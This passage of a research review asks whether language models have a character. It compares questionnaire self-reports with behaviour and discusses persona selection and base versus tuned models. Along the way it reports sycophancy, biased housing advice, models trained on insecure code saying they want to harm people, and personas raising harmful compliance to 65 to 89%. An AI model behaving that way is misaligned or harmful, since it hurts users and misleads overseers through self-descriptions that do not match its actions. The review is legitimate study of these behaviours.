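The researchers fitted a separate regression for each model and task, using the variation between the model's repeated outputs. This tested whether, for example, a model acts more agreeably on the runs where it rates itself as more agreeable. As with alpha, a model with a stable trait could fail this test, because if it always gave itself the same rating it would show no link, however agreeable it was compared with other models. The researchers also pooled the models by size and family, but matches with human patterns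 were still rare and inconsistent.

Persona prompts avoid this problem because they change the self-reports a great deal. The researchers described an agreeable character in the prompt and used logistic regression to predict from the models' answers whether the persona was present. Each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it was present by about 52 (coefficient 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (coefficient 0.03). Across three ways of writing the prompt, the sycophancy coefficient never exceeded 0.32, a factor of about 1.4. A persona with strong self-regulation also raised the matching questionnaire score without reliably changing risk-taking.

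The questionnaire was an easier test than the sycophancy task. The researchers built the personas from keywords for the trait, so a model could raise its score largely by repeating words from the prompt. In the sycophancy task, the model had to work out what an agreeable character would do when someone disagreed about a moral question, and a kind person might well keep their opinion.

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

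Jung and colleagues compared models, so stable differences between them could affect the results. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each questionnaire with a task that resembles ordinary use. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for a woman called Kelly and a man called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to people who described themselves as white or black. For morality, they gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague.

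The questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.53. But the scores did not predict how the models behaved in the tasks. For sexism and racism, the correlations between scores and behaviour were moderately to strongly negative, so models with lower sexism or racism scores often behaved worse. For the moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

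The problem is clearest in the housing results. Jung and colleagues rated neighbourhoods with an index that adds up seven standardised measures, including income, rent and unemployment. On this index, the gap in favour of white users grew from 0.86 to 3.21 between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models. Within model families, larger models generally had better questionnaire scores and wider gaps.

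Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. Differences in ability could also contribute to the negative correlation. A small model that knows little about Chicago may pick neighbourhoods almost at random and so treat everyone alike. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had a gap of 0.01. A larger model knows more about the neighbourhoods and about which questionnaire answers are offensive.

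The sexism result is less secure. The researchers counted stereotypically male and female words in the letters, but their list of "communal" words, which they treat as stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her" and leaves out "his". So a letter about a woman would seem more stereotyped just for saying "her work" where the man's letter says "his work". The models' average scores also ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, and many changed by about 0.1 between runs, so part of their ranking is probably noise.

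Some questionnaire scores were unstable too. When the answer options were in reverse order, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. Such instability would weaken a correlation with behaviour, but it would not normally make a positive correlation negative.

### A questionnaire written for language models

A questionnaire written for humans might fail to predict a model's behaviour because its items cover the wrong things. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours on which language models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

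The answers to 100 of these items formed five reliable scales, with alphas of at least 0.93. To compare them with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests. Three language models rated all of them on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how the ratings and self-reports correlated across models:

| Scale | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI ratings | People's and AI ratings |
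|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays within the request) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

People and AI raters agreed moderately well about how the models behave, but the models' self-reports correlated only 0.09 on average with people's ratings. Guardedness is the most informative example because observers saw clear differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

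Errors of measurement can hide a real relation. If the true correlation between a score and a behaviour is $r_{\text{true}}$, and the two measures have reliabilities $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Models' self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.40 with people's ratings of their verbosity. Those ratings had a reliability of 0.31, so even a perfect self-report would correlate with them at only about 0.56. Correcting for this raises the verbosity correlation to 0.71, which is fairly strong. The corrected correlations for the other four scales range from −0.18 to 0.26. Even the verbosity result is uncertain because it comes from only 25 models, and the plausible range for the uncorrected correlation is −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model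 wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

For responsiveness, self-reports matched the AI ratings much better than they matched people's ratings of the same models. A researcher who used only AI raters would have concluded that this scale works. The difference between the two correlations was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04), without correction for the number of comparisons.

Contreras concludes that the gap comes from self-report rather than borrowed human concepts, but the study can't fully separate self-report from the questionnaire format. In the same item pool, ratings of direct statements and choices in short scenarios ranked the models in unrelated orders, even when both concerned the same behaviour. So a model's answers to one kind of question may not predict its answers to another, let alone what it does in conversation.

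### When do answers match behaviour?

A study by Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the researchers behind *The Personality Illusion*, is a partial reply to that paper. They point out that the original test used broad traits, which predict specific behaviours poorly even in people, and gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. In the new study, they also asked 11 models about the exact behaviour the task would test, with statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully." They did not tell the models to act consistently with their answers.

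With the questionnaire and task in one conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions do. The average correlation was 0.40 over three of the four tasks, or 0.25 with implicit bias included. The best Big Five trait for each of those three tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07. The last column below shows how similar a model's behaviour was in the two settings:

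| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

On sycophancy, the link between scores and behaviour disappeared once the model could no longer see its questionnaire answers. The models described themselves in much the same way in both settings (0.59) but behaved differently. The questionnaire design helps to explain the difference. Each questionnaire came in two opposing versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy they had been asked to evaluate, so a questionnaire the model could still see was influencing the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

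That explanation doesn't work for honesty, where most of the link remained in separate conversations. The link also remained for implicit bias, but in the wrong direction. Models showed more stereotyping under the conditions in which they most strongly said they intended to avoid it. The researchers count this as a success for their theory, because people who try to suppress a bias show a similar effect. But the questionnaire would mislead anyone using it to choose a fair model.

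The averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. For Qwen 235B, the correlation dropped from 0.72 to −0.14, so its good result in *The Personality Illusion* may not reflect a lasting link. Assigning personas made self-reports more stable in three quarters of the model and task combinations, but it did not create a reliable link in any model that lacked one.

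Models' behaviour in one setting may predict their behaviour in another better than their self-descriptions do. *Measure what Matters* (2025) reports that situational judgement tests, in which a model chooses how to act in a described situation, predicted benchmark performance better than self-reported traits did. But benchmarks also measure ability, so this is only indirect evidence about character. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) doesn't use self-descriptions and instead looks for stable differences in records of what models do over many tasks.

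### The missing base models

The behavioural results in these studies come from tuned models. *The Personality Illusion* includes base models in its questionnaire comparison but not in its behavioural tasks. Jung and colleagues had one model they describe as a base model, Centaur, which had been further trained on data from psychology experiments. They dropped it from the behavioural analysis because it didn't follow the task instructions well enough. Contreras worked with assistants such as Claude and Gemini, as did Kocielnik and colleagues.

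Song and colleagues come closest to comparing how well scores predict behaviour before and after tuning. They found that prosocial scores rose by an average of 0.88 points after tuning. They also compared the change in each model's values profile with the change in a second profile, based on the probabilities the model assigns to different replies to users' questions. This can show whether the two profiles move in the same direction during tuning, but not whether scores predict behaviour better afterwards. Tice and colleagues tested both trait scores and harmful choices in base models, but they had only four models, and both measures used multiple-choice scenarios.

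Researchers have not yet compared how well questionnaire scores predict behaviour before and after tuning, which limits what the negative results can show about post-training. *The Personality Illusion* concludes that current alignment methods shape what models say more than how they are disposed to act. Establishing that would also require measuring the base models' behaviour, since tuning may have changed how models act as well as what they say.

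Comparing raw correlations wouldn't be enough either. The base Llama 2 7B had alphas of about 0.04, so by the formula above its scores could correlate with a perfectly measured behaviour at no more than about 0.2. For a tuned model with an alpha of 0.92, the limit is 0.96. So scores could predict behaviour much better after tuning just because they contain less noise, even if the relation between trait and behaviour had not changed.

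## Does a model have a character only after post-training?

The answer depends on what "character" means. In the weakest sense, an assistant has a patient character if it reliably describes itself as patient. In a fuller sense, it has one if it acts patiently by default, whether the user needs help with code or with a divorce. It has a disposition if a measurement taken in advance, such as a test score or the model's internal activations, predicts how patient it will be in a new situation. A character can also be a role, as in a play, that the model can take on and drop.

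A model can have a character in one sense but not in another. Tuned models' self-descriptions are fairly consistent, but their questionnaire scores have predicted their behavior poorly. A base model might play a patient nurse convincingly for twenty pages and still have no default character when the text doesn't describe anyone.

### One character among many

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a base model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a saint, a thief and a rock without sharing anyone's aims, and a base model can likewise continue the speech of a hero or a villain and drop either role when the scene ends. janus also rejected the idea that an actor behind the roles wants to play them. In pretraining, the model only predicts text that already exists, and nobody evaluates the consequences of what it writes. Nothing in training would therefore give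 it preferences about those consequences, such as a preference for making its text easier to predict.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) illustrate this in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind throughout the game, but a language model doesn't have to choose one, because it can make up each answer to fit the earlier answers. If the player gives up and has the model reveal the object several times from the same point, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with the game so far. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the character a model plays. At any point, many characters are compatible with the text, and the model has not settled on one.

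Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend this account to tuned models. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A strict version treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. If z is a kind of character, x a request and y the reply in the training data, then

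$$P(z\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x)$$

Suppose a base model assigns a 20% probability to the speaker being a patient expert, and each training reply is three times as likely to come from a patient expert as from anyone else. Five such replies raise the odds from 1:4 to about 61:1, a probability of 98%. The model then also becomes more likely to show other traits that patient experts tend to have in the pretraining text, even if no training reply displayed them. This might explain why Flan-PaLM developed a favourable profile from tasks that contain little about an assistant's manner.

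The best evidence for this account is that training can change behavior it doesn't directly teach. Models trained to write insecure code may start to say they want to harm people. Training on the same replies no longer has this effect when the user's messages explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code unasked suggests malice, while writing it on request isn't evidence about the writer's character. This difference is hard to explain if training only makes particular replies more likely.

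They also point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, as if it were human. That is weaker evidence because the phrase is common in texts on the subject and a model could repeat it without representing a human speaker.

### What is there before post-training?

If post-training selects a character, base models should already contain something like it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the models' activations. They had three tuned models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. The main direction of variation ran from fantastical figures, such as ghosts and bards, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Activations for the models' default replies were close to the consultants' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between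 the average activations for the default replies and for the role-played ones.

They then ran the tuned Gemma 2 27B model's replies through its base version and found almost the same main directions. The base model therefore distinguishes between characters in much the same way when it processes text about them. But the tuned model wrote the text, so this doesn't show which characters the base model would produce by itself.

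In a second experiment, the researchers added the axis to the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while the models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When pushed towards the Assistant end, both models described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and people with a religious purpose less often. They also mentioned agreeable traits, such as being kind or friendly, more often. Gemma mentioned fewer extraverted and neurotic traits, and Llama mentioned fewer traits related to openness.

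Some of these changes resemble tuning's effects on TRAIT scores, where agreeableness mostly rose and extraversion fell in every pair. Part of the tuned profile may therefore come from adopting the character of a helpful professional, without separate training on each trait. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant is based mainly on helpful human characters in the base model and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

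This supports the selection account, but it doesn't show that base models lean towards the Assistant by default, because a model can represent a direction without starting near either end of it. TRAIT provides better evidence for a default. It found that the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B preferred the low-psychopathy answers on most questions.

Even that default may only be the model's prediction of the advice that most people give. Those people may differ in everything else, so the default need not belong to a character. Tuning could then strengthen the tendency by selecting a speaker from that majority, so the idea that pretraining leaves tendencies is compatible with the selection account.

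Other work on internal representations also finds that much of what a model needs to represent a character is present before post-training. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), researchers can detect emotional content from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of tuned models, and tuning rearranges these representations rather than creating them. But any model that predicts human writing has to keep track of emotions, so this is evidence that base models can represent characters, not that they have a character of their own.

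To test how characters acquire habits, *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which characters reacted differently to a trigger. Afterwards, the AI assistant behaved like whichever character resembled it more. Habits transferred similarly to other personas, including some created in base models with a few example dialogues. Habits can therefore attach to a type of character even when post-training has not made one character the default.

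### What could post-training create?

The argument in *Simulators* applies less well to tuned models, and Shanahan and colleagues were also writing mainly about base models. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's replies and adjust it accordingly, so the consequences of its output do shape it. Post-training could therefore create preferences that no character in the pretraining text had. Marks and colleagues accept this possibility and expect it to grow as developers do more post-training.

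There is some evidence that a tuned model's character extends beyond the assistant role. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model prefers, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such pairs of tasks, it consistently favoured the side that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

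Here the model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. However, either a preference between tasks or a learned avoidance of dangerous text could explain the result in this example. The researchers also found that tuned models strongly resist continuing certain extremely harmful texts even outside a conversation. Testing the model on pairs of harmless tasks, one it likes and one it dislikes, would distinguish the two explanations.

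A tuned model's self-description also persists outside the chat format. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tried to elicit life stories from tuned models with the prompt "Tell me about yourself". The models described themselves as an AI even when the question appeared as plain text to be continued. The base models in Moon and colleagues' study had answered almost the same prompt in the voices of many different people. Base and tuned models therefore differ clearly in whether they have a stable self-description.

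Other behaviour depends much more on the prompt's format. Given the plain text "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a programming file instead of writing a poem. Marks and colleagues report that tuned models usually resemble base models when prompted without the chat format. They also cite studies that compared the internal features of base and tuned models and found that only a small share, under 1% in one case, were specific to the tuned model. Many of these features related to refusals, questions about the model's emotions or the markers of the chat format. This is evidence against the view that post-training builds a character from nothing, though a few new features could still greatly affect behaviour.

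*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes an exchange in which Lindsey asks how a model playing the Assistant differs from the same model playing John F. Kennedy. One possible difference is that post-training gives the Assistant a special status inside the model. Lindsey considers this an empirical question and thinks a lot of evidence challenges it. Another is that Kennedy was a real person, whereas the Assistant has no original outside the model for the model to misrepresent. The Assistant's description of itself can still be wrong about how the model behaves, as the weak links between questionnaire answers and behaviour show.

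### How easily does a tuned model drop the role?

*The Assistant Axis* found that tuned models can be moved out of the Assistant role fairly easily. This counts against the role having a special status, which should make it harder to displace than other roles. When prompted to play a person likely to comply with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers in 65 to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% without the prompt. Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, wrote that it was born in São Paulo when its activations were pushed away from the Assistant.

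The models also moved away from the Assistant in ordinary conversations when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature, but stayed close to it when helping with code and writing. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. They tested open models from 2024 and 2025, and newer assistants may drift less.

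Position on the axis also predicted behaviour. The models gave a first reply in one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful request. The nearer the first reply was to the Assistant, the less often they complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. This link is about as strong as the one between people's intentions and their actions, and much stronger than most links between questionnaire scores and behaviour. But the variation came from assigning very different roles, including an angel and a demon, so the result shows that a temporary role predicts behaviour. It doesn't establish that models differ in their lasting dispositions.

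*Open Character Training* (2025) gave three open models 11 different personas through additional training, and found these more robust than personas created by prompting or by changing activations. It tracked the changes through the models' choices, which avoids the problems of self-report. Since one method produced all 11 personas, developers have a lot of freedom over the default character. The result doesn't show whether training created the personas or selected them from characters the base model could already simulate.

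### Is it personality in the human sense?

Zierahn and colleagues object that most of this research gives models Big Five inventories without asking whether the assumptions behind the inventories apply to them. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, they compare models' test responses with six defining characteristics of personality and find that the responses don't fully meet any of them. On this view, tuning can't give a model a human personality just by making its answers more consistent.

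This conflicts with the selection account less than it seems to. Marks and colleagues ascribe human-like traits to the Assistant as a character, and warn against ascribing them to the network that produces it. Zierahn and colleagues call for tests of what models do and new ways to describe stable behaviour specific to language models. They do not rule out that a tuned model has a default way of acting that its base model lacks.

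They do present a problem for anyone who expects the Assistant's traits to be organised like a person's. *Personality Without Persons?*, a separate study of 244 models by the same team, found that four of the five traits varied together so closely across models that they were almost a single score. Sühr and colleagues also failed to find five separate traits within single models when they had each model answer in the role of many different people.

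### Do unstable answers mean that there is no character?

A base model that contradicts itself may have no character to express, or it may be switching between characters. Suppose half of the people who could be speaking are outgoing and half are reserved. An outgoing person agrees with "is talkative" 90% of the time and with "tends to be quiet" 10% of the time, and a reserved person does the reverse. Agreeing or disagreeing with both statements counts as a contradiction. The table shows how often three invented respondents contradict themselves:

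| Respondent | Questions asked separately | First answer stays in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 18% | 18% |
| Perfect predictor of the mixed group | 50% | 18% |
| Random answers | 50% | 50% |

When the questions are asked separately, the perfect predictor gives each answer a probability of 0.5, because it has no information about the speaker, so its answers look exactly like those of a respondent answering at random. Once it has agreed with "is talkative", the speaker is outgoing with a probability of 0.9, and the probability of agreeing with "tends to be quiet" falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Its answers are then as consistent as one person's. Contradictions between separate questions are therefore weak evidence that a model can't represent a character.

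*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* applies the same reasoning to short descriptions. A few facts fit many people, so separate runs can differ in anything the description leaves out. The paper says this "is not a model error". The remedy is to add each new trait to the prompt or to start with a long life story.

The researchers also tested whether base models behave like a mixture of people, using seven matched pairs of base and tuned models and conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs and task-based dialogues. If a model has learned how people write, human text should be about as predictable to it as its own. This was nearly true of the base models, but the tuned models predicted their own text very well and human text much less well. Still, the base models sometimes strayed from the dialogue, and they may lose track of a speaker's aims in long dialogues.

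A base model can answer each prompt as a different person, which explains some of the inconsistency of base models on the IPIP-NEO, where each prompt contained a single item and a short biography. But it can't explain all of the inconsistency. Serapio-García and colleagues recorded the most probable option, so they were not drawing a different speaker at random for every item. Some biographies also described the person's traits directly. And PaLM 62B's raw answers to opposite items tended to rise and fall together, which would not happen with any plausible mixture of people.

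The argument is also a reason to doubt the tuned models' consistency. Knowing that someone likes to garden is little help in predicting how they would answer 60 items on neuroticism, so a model that turns such a hint into a detailed and coherent profile may be relying on a stereotype. Similarly, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that tuned models produced differences between groups roughly twice as large as the real ones.

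### What should happen when the persona is clear?

The accounts make different predictions for a base model whose prompt leaves little doubt about the speaker:

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Post-training creates the character | The base model plays the persona poorly, or plays it well but has no default without it |
| Post-training selects the character | The base model plays the persona consistently and switches to another just as easily |
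| Neither model has a human personality | The base model may play the persona, but its scores lack the structure and links to behaviour found in people |
| Pretraining leaves tendencies | The base model plays the persona, but the same leanings show through in different personas, and tuning strengthens them |

Base models can play a persona, but how well they do it depends on the task. Giving them long life stories made their survey answers more consistent, and newer base models imitated groups better than their tuned versions did. But the base Llama 3.1 70B model kept answering "yes" about 55% of the time, even with 60 answers from the same politician in its prompt.

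The largest comparison of base and tuned models, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, covers more than questionnaires. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The tasks included judging whether a word exists, choosing between gambles and playing economic games. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to a participant's actual response, given the session up to that point.

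Base models did better on average than all three kinds of post-trained model. The gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision. Psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 small, but the differences were consistent. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Developers train models to answer reasoning questions correctly, while people often get them wrong, so part of the gap may reflect ability more than character.

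The tuned models did even worse in their own chat format. The format may call up the Assistant, but the drop could also occur because a transcript of someone else's experiment is unusual in a chat. The gap between base and tuned models without the format shows that post-training also changes predictions outside the Assistant's usual setting.

Adding interview-style information about each participant, such as age, gender, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, barely helped. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, with the same pattern in base and tuned models. It remained negligible in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter.

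The transcript already contained the participant's earlier responses, which probably reveal more about the next one than a list of facts does. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when the description is all the model has, and its result may only appear to contradict the selection account, which predicts that a base model will adapt to a described person. The experiment does show that adding personal details doesn't reliably help a model predict an individual, before or after tuning.

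Part of the base models' advantage may come from representing disagreement. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which base models worked best where people's answers varied widely, and tuned models worked best where one answer dominated. This fits the idea that post-training narrows a mixture of speakers to one. But representing disagreement doesn't fully explain the results of Binz and colleagues, because the tuned models' most probable predictions were also less accurate.

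The prediction about leanings that show through every persona has been tested the least. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, base models understated the differences between groups. A pull towards the model's own default could cause this, but so could uncertainty about what a party label or an income implies. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving a base model pairs of opposite personas and checking whether its errors always point in the same direction.

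Post-training also doesn't have to narrow a model to one character. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a tuned model further trained on human responses from psychology experiments. It predicted people's responses on new tasks better by 0.28 standard deviations. How post-training affects a model's range of characters therefore depends on whose responses developers train it to produce.
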